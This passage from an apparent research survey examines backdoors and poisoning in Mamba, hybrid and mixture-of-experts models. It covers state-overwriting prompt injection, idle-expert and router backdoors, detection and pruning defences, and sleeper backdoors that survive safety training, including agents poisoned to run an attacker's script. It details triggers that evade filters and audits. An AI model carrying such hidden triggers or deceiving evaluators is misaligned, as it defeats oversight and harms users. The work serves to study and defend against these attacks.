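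An attacker using BadScan can make the network fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives. Comparisons with other attacks can therefore be misleading. *BadViM*, for instance, lists BadScan's attack success rate on ImageNet as 6%, but that figure is the network's accuracy on triggered images, where a low number means the attack worked.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes three places where an attacker can put a backdoor: the training data, the parameters and the computational graph, which is the sequence of operations the network performs. Poisoned training data changes the parameters, and later training can change them back. BadScan changes the graph, so its trigger check works whatever values the parameters have. Retraining can't remove it because training doesn't alter the graph.

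Deshmukh and colleagues tested this by taking VMamba models attacked on ImageNet and training them on clean CIFAR-10 images, either fine-tuning the existing parameters or starting again from scratch. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on triggered ones.

| Attack | After fine-tuning | After training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 80.1 / 78.4 | 93.8 / 93.6 |
| Warping | 80.5 / 82.8 | 93.4 / 93.8 |
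| Reflection | 81.2 / 67.8 | 94.0 / 93.8 |
| BadScan | 91.1 / 9.3 | 94.0 / 15.0 |

BadScan survived both kinds of training. The other rows are weaker evidence about whether data poisoning persists than they seem. A network trained from scratch on clean data keeps none of its old parameters, so a backdoor planted by poisoning can't survive. The fine-tuned networks learned ten new classes, which didn't include the attacker's target class from ImageNet. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the poisoned networks on clean examples of the original task.

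Childress and colleagues cite a similar result from Langford and colleagues. A backdoor in the graph still had an attack success rate of 96.2% after the experimenters reset all the parameters and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data, while the rate for an ordinary patch backdoor fell below 2%. Langford and colleagues also found that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added structure.

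These attacks don't set state-space models apart from other architectures. BadScan's scrambling depends on how VMamba reads images, but an attacker can add a branch to any network. Childress and colleagues describe backdoors of this type in convolutional networks and language models, and some that a compromised compiler adds after training. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check also works with any classifier.

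Copying the trained parameters into a trusted version of VMamba's code removes BadScan, but it doesn't remove a backdoor learned from poisoned data, which is stored in the parameters. This won't help someone who receives only a compiled model, which combines the graph and the parameters. Childress and colleagues reported that the security company Protect AI had flagged structures that look like graph backdoors in models on Hugging Face, but that no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate them.

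### Text that overwrites Mamba's memory

Le Mercier and colleagues describe a prompt attack that interferes with a language model's hidden state without poisoning its training. The attacker puts a short text in the middle of a prompt to overwrite that state and make Mamba lose what came before the text.

Their argument for why this should work uses Mamba's update rule. Suppose each token of the overwriting text multiplies the old state by a factor of at most ρ, which is below 1. After L tokens, no more than ρ^L of the old state is left. New content outweighs the old once

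L > log(H / m) / (−log ρ)

where H is the size of the old state and m is the largest contribution that a single token of this kind can make. If H is 100 times m and ρ is 0.5, seven tokens are enough. If ρ is 0.99, the formula requires 459. The slowest-decaying part of the state determines ρ, so the argument guarantees a short attack only if some tokens make every part decay quickly.

Such tokens seem to exist for Mamba's first layer. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for sequences of six tokens that would leave the first layer's state almost the same whether or not a scientific abstract came before them. The best sequence produced states with a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means two states point in the same direction.

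To measure the effect on a whole model, they built a benchmark from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, with two true-or-false questions about each. In the main test, the model reads one target abstract, then the overwriting text, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. The score is

max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. They tried seven overwriting texts in plain language. Some tell the model to ignore or forget what it has read, and others imitate an answer that the model has supposedly already given.

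| Model | Type | Without overwriting text | With it (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Selective state-space | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Selective state-space | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
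| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

The scores for Mamba-2 and Nemotron aren't directly comparable with the others because their prompts also included an instruction to remember the target abstract.

Mamba's score fell with all seven texts, and the worst cut its accuracy from about 62% to 51%, which is close to guessing. Averaged over several versions of the prompt, five of the seven texts caused a statistically significant loss of 5 to 8 percentage points. Neither small transformer allows a conclusive comparison, because Pythia's score had almost no room to fall and SmolLM3, whose score barely moved, is instruction-tuned. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, so they base their claim that the weakness is architectural mainly on the mechanism.

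The first layer's hidden state, however, is evidently only part of the explanation. Le Mercier and colleagues used an automated search to find texts that overwrite that state even more thoroughly, and most of these did less damage on the benchmark than the plain texts. When they searched instead for texts that produce unusually large outputs from a middle layer, the best one did more damage than six of the seven plain texts.

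In a separate test, an imitation answer stating that the model had deleted the earlier content lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, and an almost identical one stating that it had kept the content lowered it by 5.4 points. The drop therefore did not come simply from following an instruction to forget. Mamba may have learned in pretraining that the text before an answer matters little once the answer appears. That would also lead it to overwrite its state, but the overwriting would then be a learned habit that different training might change.

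### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

In Mamba-2, each head (a separate part of a layer, with its own state) has a single decay factor. One token can therefore wipe a whole head, but an attacker has to affect many heads together. The seven plain texts had mixed effects, and some raised the score. Le Mercier and colleagues then used another language model to propose and refine new texts. Of the 95 it tried, 37 brought Mamba-2's score to zero, and all 37 were imitation answers. The starting score of 0.117 is an accuracy of only about 56%, so the fall to guessing is about six percentage points.

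The hybrids did much better. None of the seven texts had much effect on Jamba, even though it consists mostly of Mamba blocks. Nemotron, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, scored 0.900 or above with six of the texts but dropped to 0.683 with the other, a fake spam warning. These results fit the idea that attention recovers what the recurrent layers have lost, but both hybrids are also more capable than the pure Mamba models, which could explain part of their resistance.

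One optimised text did reduce Jamba's score to zero. It contained a special token that marks the end of a document, and it had the same effect on Mamba and on Pythia, which has no recurrent state. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Special tokens can also disrupt attention, and Le Mercier and colleagues don't regard this collapse as specific to recurrence.

Le Mercier and colleagues rely more on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model has to process. Adding a combination of overwriting techniques before the hidden instruction raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74% on Jamba and from 40% to 51% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a transformer, but lowered it from 27% to 17% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They call this clean evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models, but their results for the separate techniques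 suggest otherwise. One technique, an imitation answer, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama when used alone. The combination lowered the rate on the larger Llama because it also included an instruction to ignore earlier text, which made the attack less effective on that model.

### What overwriting implies for a stored trigger

None of these models had a backdoor, so any conclusion about sleeper behaviour is an inference. If an ordinary passage can make Mamba lose an abstract, it might also make it lose a trigger. A backdoor in a pure Mamba model could then fail whenever such a passage came between the trigger and the output. Users whose prompts contain earlier questions and answers might block the backdoor without knowing it was there.

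But a trigger is easier to retain than an abstract, because a backdoor only needs the model to remember whether the trigger appeared, while answering questions about an abstract takes many details. Nothing in Mamba's training singled out those details as important, whereas poisoned training rewards the model for remembering the trigger. The model could therefore learn to store that information in the parts of the state that overwriting affects least. An experimenter could test this by planting a backdoor in Mamba and comparing its attack success rate with and without an overwriting text after the trigger.

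Overwriting is also not a very practical defence. Someone could insert memory-clearing text after each untrusted document, but the model would lose the document's useful content along with any trigger.

### A backdoor that waits thousands of steps

Parmar proposes a backdoor that exploits how long information can last in the hidden state. In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital uses a Mamba model to monitor patients, with one reading a minute over 72 hours. The trigger is a ten-minute pattern in the vital signs, and nothing unusual happens at first. At least 1,000 steps later, the model reports that a critical patient is stable. Methods that examine the model's internal state when the trigger appears would find little, because the state would have changed only slightly.

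The paper predicts that such a backdoor would still work more than 60% of the time after 50,000 steps in a small Mamba model, compared with less than 10% in a transformer and less than 15% in an LSTM. The planned experiment would fine-tune a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, on text with 2% poison, but every result in its table is marked "pending". The paper's conclusion describes all of its new attacks as empirically validated, but its list of limitations states that the delayed backdoor is supported only by theoretical predictions. Parmar presents a pilot experiment as complementary, but it planted no backdoor. It measured how much small changes to the input could alter the output of a simplified state-space model without Mamba's selective gating.

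The predicted delay would require extremely slow decay. In the single-component version of Mamba with A = −1, a third of the trigger remains after 50,000 steps only if the average step size is about 0.00002. With a step size of 0.001, which was small enough for a trigger to persist through 1,000 tokens, only about 2 × 10^(−22) of it remains after 50,000 steps. A model might learn to decay that slowly in a few components, but nobody has shown that poisoned training would cause this.

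Parmar also predicts that a small Mamba model will lose about 47% of the facts placed in an ordinary document of 32,000 tokens, and more than 80% if the filler is unusually varied. This makes the prediction of 60% after 50,000 steps look optimistic, because the same kind of hidden state would have to lose about half of those facts yet retain a trigger for longer. That is possible if training protects the trigger in particular.

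The backdoor also has to activate at the right time. To activate after a fixed number of steps, the model needs something like a clock. A slowly decaying value could serve as one, but small differences in the text would change how fast it decays. It would be easier for the model to store the trigger and activate the backdoor on a second cue, such as a particular kind of request.

Even if the planned experiment succeeds, the comparison with GPT-2 Small won't be a fair test of architecture. GPT-2 Small can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a trigger 10,000 tokens back is no longer in its input. A transformer with a context of 50,000 tokens or more could attend to the trigger directly. The closest existing evidence for delayed behaviour in recurrent systems comes from the LSTM agent and the robot world models. Those experiments covered at most a few hundred steps, and the attackers trained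 the delay deliberately.

An attack may not need a hidden state to work across a long delay. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes agents that continue an attack across separate sessions after a single initial trigger. The agent saves its progress in an external memory, reads it back in the next session and takes the next step when conditions are right. The researchers trained the model on single-session examples of all the steps together and found that the steps could combine into a complete attack. Because the external memory carries the information between sessions, the method doesn't depend on how the model carries information from one token to the next. The supposed advantage of recurrent models for delayed attacks therefore largely disappears for agents with this kind of memory.

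### Sleeper behaviour in recurrent and hybrid language models

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains sleeper behaviour into a pure Mamba language model or into RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. The attacks on Vim and VMamba concern image classifiers, Le Mercier and colleagues attacked unpoisoned models, and Parmar's experiment has no results yet. The LSTM text classifiers and agents are recurrent, but they are much smaller than current language models and lack their pretraining.

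*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses fine-tuning to plant backdoors in several language models, including two hybrids, the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as three-quarters Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, and one-quarter full attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer compares each new piece of information with what its state already predicts and updates the state with only the difference.

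Qwen3.5 relies heavily on its recurrent layers. According to *What Broke &amp; Why*, removing them multiplies the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. But a backdoor in such a model could still depend on attention to find its trigger. An experimenter could test this by stopping the attention layers from reading the trigger's tokens and their later copies, while leaving the recurrent layers unchanged. If the attack success rate stayed high, the recurrent state would be enough to carry the backdoor. A comparison with a transformer would still require a second model with the same size and pretraining.

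## Poisoned experts and routers in mixture-of-experts models

The main reason to suspect that mixture-of-experts models are a special risk is that a backdoor could be placed in rarely used experts and activated when the router sends tokens to them in response to a trigger. How much this matters depends on how rarely those experts are actually used.

### How idle an expert can be

Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, and a developer fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each expert processes 1.25 million of them (10 million × 8/64). An expert that the router picks for only 0.1% of tokens processes 10,000.

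Now suppose a trigger sends a further 10,000 poisoned tokens to one expert. They would make up less than 1% of the evenly used expert's training tokens, but half of the idle expert's. If someone later fine-tunes the model on a million clean tokens, about 125,000 would reach the evenly used expert and 1,000 would reach the idle one. A backdoor should therefore be easier to plant in an idle expert and should last longer there, but only if the trigger sends tokens to that expert. If an attacker picks a trigger without knowing how the router will treat it, poisoned tokens will probably reach the idle expert about as rarely as clean ones do.

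Load balancing works against this kind of dormancy. During pretraining, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, often in the form

N × Σ_i f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With 64 experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 when use is perfectly even and close to 64 when every token goes to the same expert. Training therefore moves tokens towards neglected experts, and few should stay idle across the whole pretraining mix.

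But the penalty averages over many kinds of text, so an expert can still be idle on a particular task. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, measured expert use in several MoE models. Often only one to three experts dominated a layer on scientific papers, compared with up to eight on general web text. Wang and colleagues, whose BadMoE attack relies on such differences, report a more extreme example from OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and would use each for 12.5% of tokens if use were equal. The router picked one expert for 4% of the tokens in general instructions but 72% in a summarisation task, and another for 10% and 55%. Clean fine-tuning on a mix of tasks might therefore reach a backdoor that fine-tuning on a single task would miss.

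### A backdoor in two little-used experts

In BadMoE, the attacker picks two experts in one layer that are rarely used on the target task, then searches for a two-token trigger that the router tends to send to them. The attacker then trains those experts and the attention layers on data that is 1% poisoned, without changing the router. Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. DeepSeek-MoE has shared experts that process every token, in addition to its routed ones.

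Average ASR over three runs was between 98.3% and 100% on all three models in sentiment and topic classification, and between 97.8% and 100% when the backdoor made the model insult the user or refuse a request. It was lower only in emotion classification, at 61.6% on Mixtral, 76.3% on OLMoE and 92.6% on DeepSeek-MoE. Clean accuracy was never more than a point below that of a model fine-tuned without poison.

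Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with other experts to see how much the choice of idle experts contributed to the attack's success. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Experts chosen | Insults, Mixtral | Insults, OLMoE | News topics, Mixtral | News topics, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Median use | 96.2 | 74.7 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
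| Most used | 84.5 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Random | 80.8 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 98.4 |

The least-used experts gave the highest ASR in three of the four columns, but ASR didn't fall steadily as use increased. On OLMoE, the busiest experts gave a higher ASR than those with median use in both tasks. Clean performance was about the same whichever experts the attacker chose, so a backdoor in busy experts did not noticeably disturb normal behaviour.

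In the insult task on Mixtral, the router picked the two "little-used" experts for 20% and 22% of ordinary tokens, close to the 25% expected under even use. Dormancy therefore can't explain much of the attack's success on that model. It is a more plausible explanation on OLMoE, where the two experts handled only 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens.

Wang and colleagues did just as well with an ordinary attack that used a fixed phrase as the trigger and trained all the experts. The insult backdoor reached 98% on Mixtral and 100% on OLMoE. This is their most relevant result for data poisoning, because someone who only supplies data to a developer who fine-tunes the experts could probably achieve much the same.

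They also tested whether routing an input to the poisoned experts is enough to trigger the attack. Replacing the two poisoned experts with clean copies cut the number of successful attacks from at least 196 in 200 to zero on every model, while replacing two other experts made no difference. But when they forced the router to send ordinary inputs to the poisoned experts, the attacker's output never appeared in 200 attempts.

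The formula for an MoE layer helps explain this. The poisoned experts change the layer's output by

Σ_i α_i(q) Δ_i(q)

where α_i is the router's weight for expert i and Δ_i is the difference between the outputs of the poisoned and clean versions of that expert for a token's vector q. The change stays small on ordinary inputs if either the weights or the differences are small. Forced routing makes the weights large, yet the model still behaves normally, so the poisoned experts must themselves respond differently to triggered and ordinary tokens. That would also explain why busy experts can hold a backdoor without harming clean performance.

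### Attackers who control the router

The BadSwitch attack, from *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), requires more control. The attacker looks for the experts whose gradients differ most between triggered and clean examples, then trains the model with triggered inputs confined to those experts. In the paper's main tests, half of the training data carried the trigger, compared with 1% for BadMoE.

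Across Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE, the attack success rate ranged from 90.4% to 100% on classification and from 52.9% to 100% on text generation. The backdoor sometimes reduced performance on clean inputs. On news topics, QwenMoE's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 75.0%, a loss an owner would probably notice.

It is unclear how much confining triggered inputs to selected experts helped the attack. When Zhao and colleagues let triggered inputs use all eight of Switch Transformer's experts, ASR on sentence sentiment was 87.0%, close to the 90.4% in their main results. The same default settings gave 78.4% and 69.9% in two of their other experiments, so a three-point gap is weak evidence that confinement helped. Restricting triggered inputs to randomly chosen experts lowered ASR to about 42–53%, so a bad choice of experts can hurt the attack.

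The backdoors mostly persisted after partial retraining on clean data. On Switch Transformer, persistence was between 0.82 and 0.93 on the four tasks. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy on both text-generation tasks by more than 16 points.

Confinement must also continue when the model is in use, so something has to recognise the trigger and restrict the routing. Wang and colleagues retested BadSwitch with the models' own routers, without restricting the routing. The attack success rate was below 10% in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task and 15.7% in the other. An attack that needs special routing during use is closer to BadScan's altered code than to data poisoning.

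An attacker can avoid that requirement by training the router. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a three-stage attack that trains a router to send tokens to chosen experts when the trigger appears and to treat ordinary text as before. The change is stored in the model's parameters, so nobody has to intervene later. The attack would be harder for someone who only supplies data because, as Wang, Li and Li point out, developers often freeze the router when they fine-tune large MoE models.

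### Poisoning by data alone

The clearest evidence on attackers who only supply data comes from image models. In *BadPatches*, Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) changed a small share of the training images and their labels, then trained four vision MoE models in the usual way. Three of these models discard many of an image's patches before the experts process them. They tend to keep patches that show objects rather than background, so a trigger in a corner might never reach an expert.

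They compared one black square in the corner with 16 smaller squares of the same total area, placed on the most eye-catching patches. The table gives ASR in percent, with the corner square first and the scattered squares second.

| Model | Dataset | Patches kept | 0.05% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | ImageNet | 50% | 1.6 / 84.5 | 63.6 / 93.3 |
| E³ | Imagenette | 30% | 82.5 / 92.1 | 87.4 / 94.1 |
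| ViMoE | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 15.6 / 87.1 | 45.2 / 94.2 |
| pMoE | CelebA | 25% | 58.5 / 96.6 | 76.3 / 98.3 |

The scattered squares worked better in every case, and the gap was very large on V-MoE at 0.05% poison. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute the gap to the router, which discards or splits up the corner trigger. Another of their experiments fits that explanation. When they divided the pictures into fewer, larger patches, the corner square was more likely to share a patch with part of an object, and its ASR on V-MoE rose from 63.6% to 81.5% at 0.1% poison.

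Discarded patches can't be the whole explanation, however, because ViMoE keeps every patch and still had a gap of 71 points at 0.05% poison. The corner square also did best on the two models that discard the most patches. Part of the advantage may come from having 16 copies of the trigger near the object, which could help against a dense model too. Lee and colleagues found that a repeated trigger worked very well on four image networks without experts.

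The same poisoning rate also gives very different numbers of poisoned images. At 0.05%, V-MoE's training set contained about 640, while E³'s would have contained about five, because Imagenette has only around 10,000 training images. An ASR of 82.5% from five images is surprisingly high, and the results for E³ need independent confirmation.

Backdoors planted this way were fairly easy to remove with fine-tuning, though pruning did little. Te Lintelo and colleagues first pruned the 10–30% of neurons in V-MoE's experts that clean images activated least, which lowered ASR by at most 2.4 points. Five passes of clean fine-tuning then cut the scattered trigger's ASR from 93.3% to between 31% and 35%, a persistence of about 0.35, and the corner trigger's ASR from 63.6% to about 4%. The scattered trigger relied on busy experts that also process the main objects in a picture, so clean images kept retraining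 them. That fits the idle-expert argument, but the corner trigger's result fits less well, because the router often ignores the patches containing that trigger.

### The missing dense model

None of these three groups tried the same poison on a dense model of similar size, so their results don't show that MoE models are easier to backdoor than dense ones. No one appears to have published that comparison for language models.

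A fair comparison would need two dense models, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion, because OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them for each token. If OLMoE learned a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than either dense model, with the same pretraining data, routing would be a plausible cause. If it needed more examples than one dense model but fewer than the other, size could explain the result.

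### Clean fine-tuning and the removal of experts

Wang and colleagues compared how well the insult backdoor persists in Mixtral when planted with several different triggers. They trained the same experts and attention layers each time, then applied standard defences. The word filter deletes out-of-place words from the prompt. The table gives ASR in percent from a single run.

| Trigger | No defence | Word filter | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning |
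|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 97.5 | 36.5 | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Topic-related word | 96.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 | 19.5 |
| Phrase about the date | 99.0 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 11.0 |
| BadMoE's optimised trigger | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 |

BadMoE's backdoor had a persistence of 0.985 after clean fine-tuning, while the others ranged from 0.79 to 0.92. After more thorough fine-tuning, with three passes over 4,000 clean examples, BadMoE's ASR was still 92.5%. Since training could change the same parts of the model in every case, the trigger must account for the differences. The optimised trigger may have led training to store the backdoor in the chosen experts, while the ordinary triggers left more of it in the attention layers. But Mixtral's chosen experts were not very idle, so dormancy does not obviously explain the result. To test the effect of dormancy directly, one could plant the backdoor in idle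 experts in one copy of OLMoE and in busy experts in another, then fine-tune both on the same clean data.

The word filter result is weak evidence about routing. Wang and colleagues chose the optimised trigger partly because it sounded natural, so a filter for unnatural words was always likely to miss it.

One defence specific to MoE models is to delete the experts that clean inputs use least. This reduced BadMoE's ASR to zero on both Mixtral and OLMoE without knowledge of the trigger. But it also lowered accuracy on an unrelated product-classification task, from 74.8% to 46.3% on Mixtral and from 52.0% to 24.0% on OLMoE. The pruning was severe because it removed every expert that was used less than average.

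More selective pruning can do much less harm to a model's performance. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), which is about saving memory rather than removing backdoors, reports that deleting a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B barely reduced performance outside text generation. Deleting half lowered the score on one writing task by 22 points. Whether deleting a quarter would remove a backdoor depends on where the backdoor is.

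Wang and colleagues also tried blocking the least-used experts instead of removing them, and sending their tokens to other experts. They blocked two of Mixtral's eight experts per layer and eight of OLMoE's 64. The attack success rate fell to 18.0% on Mixtral and 0.5% on OLMoE. OLMoE's accuracy on product classification fell only to 47.0%, but its score for summaries dropped by about 30%.

Both defences assume that the backdoor sits in idle experts. An attacker who expected these defences could use busy experts instead, which still gave attack success rates of 84.5% to 100% in the earlier comparison.

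### What a routing log can reveal

A defender who logs expert use needs a baseline for ordinary traffic. The pattern of expert use is quite stable on a given kind of text, and Wang, Li and Li found that about 1,000 samples were enough to estimate it with a correlation of at least 0.98. An attacker could use the pattern too, since Wang, Li and Li recovered much of it without access to the fine-tuning data, using text that the model generated freely.

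BadMoE barely changed how often each expert was used overall. Even when every input contained the trigger, the poisoned experts were used less than the median expert. A two-token trigger in a long prompt adds very little to an expert's total use, so it is hard to detect from those totals. Counting expert use separately for each token might work better, but the defender would then have to rule out many rare, harmless patterns.

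Wang and colleagues also gave the defender a trusted clean copy of Mixtral for comparison. They measured how well several signals separated the backdoored model from one that had received the same fine-tuning without poison, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two signals based on routing scored 0.43 and 0.49. The size of the experts' outputs scored 0.88 and detected 55% of the test prompts with 1% false alarms. Separating triggered from clean inputs within the backdoored model was harder, and all the signals combined scored 0.58.

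The routing signals probably failed because harmless fine-tuning also changes routing. Wang, Li and Li found that training a model's attention layers noticeably shifted expert use, even with the router frozen. Comparing the model with a clean copy correctly identified the two experts that the attacker had modified, but ordinary fine-tuning changed its experts by about as much, so a defender could tell where the model had changed but not whether the change was malicious.

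Some MoE backdoors can also depend on conditions that an audit doesn't reproduce. In models such as V-MoE, each expert can process only a limited number of patches per batch, so how the model processes a picture can depend on the others in its batch. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes a backdoor tied to this limit. In its dormant mode, another component suppresses the backdoor, so even pictures containing the trigger get ordinary predictions. Several standard detectors missed it in that mode. One raised an alarm on traffic signs, but for the wrong class. Auditors would have to vary the batches as well as the pictures to have a good chance of catching such a backdoor.

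### When experts disagree

Having many experts can also help a defender if some of them don't learn the backdoor. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) studied this in graph neural networks. These models classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, based partly on their neighbours. The trigger is a small group of extra items that the attacker attaches to a target.

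They trained a plain MoE version with 48 experts on poisoned data and tested each expert separately. About 20% of the experts had an ASR below 20%. These experts did little to protect the whole model, because its router sent them fewer than 20% of the triggered items.

Feng and colleagues used disagreement to find the poisoned items. For each item v, they compute

s(v) = Σ_n KL(y_n ‖ ȳ)

where y_n is expert n's set of class probabilities, ȳ is the average over all experts, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are ten experts and two classes. If all ten give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the score is 0. If the trigger leads eight of them to give the attacker's class 0.9 while two still give the correct class 0.9, the score is about 2.5. But if the trigger fools all ten, the score is 0 again, so the method works only when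 some experts resist.

To make that more likely, Feng and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes experts to rely on different neighbours. They then flagged items whose score was more than one standard deviation above the mean, and retrained the router to rely less on the majority for those items. If the scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of items even without poison. False alarms do limited harm because flagged items stay in the data and only get a softer training label.

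Across three attacks and four datasets, ASR was between 0% and 3.2%, compared with 90–100% for an ordinary graph network trained on the same poison. Clean accuracy was usually as good or better. With 12 experts instead of 48, ASR under one attack was above 25% on three datasets. Expert disagreement was more reliable than a defence without experts, which randomly removes links and checks how much the predictions change. But that defence also kept ASR below 6% in 11 of the 12 cases, with an ASR of about 50% in the other.

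These experiments also come closest to giving an MoE model and an ordinary one the same poison. They include another group's MoE design, which adds noise to resist tampering but has no check for disagreement. Its ASR was 84–99% under one attack and 31–77% under another, compared with 93–100% and 96–100% for the ordinary network. The models were not matched in size, and the added noise may explain some of the difference, but the results show no sign that using experts made these networks easier to poison.

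The method would need changes before it could work on a large language model. In Feng and colleagues' model, each final-layer expert predicts a class, so the predictions are easy to compare, but an expert inside a language model only contributes to a vector that later layers transform. Measuring disagreement also requires running every expert on each suspect input, which loses the saving in computation that makes MoE models attractive. The defender also has to control training, so the method can't help someone who suspects a backdoor in a finished model they have downloaded.

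## Whether backdoors survive later training

A base model usually goes through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. A backdoor planted early is useful to an attacker only if it survives these stages. Results from single architectures are mixed. Clean fine-tuning barely weakened BadMoE's backdoor and most of those in BERT, but the backdoors in V-MoE lost most of their attack success rate.

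### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this question is Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family, whose architecture isn't public, to have one of two backdoors. One was the backdoor from the coding example, with a later year as its trigger. The other made the model output a fixed hateful sentence when a marker appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently.

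The backdoors often survived all three training methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason, in text hidden from the user, about deceiving the training process. The latter kept their extra persistence even when the researchers trained them to skip the hidden reasoning. Adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests and still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors most effectively, especially from smaller models.

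Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and built the backdoors on purpose. Their experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that someone who only contributes data could plant one that survives.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested that weaker kind of attacker in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks measurably persisted. The simplest, which made the model produce gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not persist.

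Those attacks changed only what a chatbot wrote. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, all dense transformers, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The attacker in this scenario can only add documents to the web text and doesn't know the architecture.

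The experiments tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and a family of ordinary-looking file paths that users might mention themselves. They also compared two kinds of poison: imitation conversations that showed the behaviour, and ordinary prose that stated the rule as fact.

With file paths as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 92.7% after all the clean training when the poison was prose documents, and 3.2% when it was imitation conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned belief. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the difference between the two kinds of poison is larger than the difference between any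 two model sizes.

Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. After the clean training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks, so an owner who tested only normal behaviour would not have found the backdoor.

### One success in 32 tries

The figure of 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the trigger 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. If the command appears with probability p in each try, the chance of at least one success is

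1 − (1 − p)^32

A backdoor that works 2% of the time would score about 48% by this measure. The table compares the measure with the share of single tries that succeeded, after all post-training and with the prose documents. Figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Single tries |
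|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues defend the generous measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their measure is reasonable for judging the danger, but 50.9% is the right figure to compare with studies that try each prompt once.

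ASR rises with model size by either measure, but results vary widely between runs. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seed, yet their scores for the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the rare string, their range overlaps with those of both other sizes.

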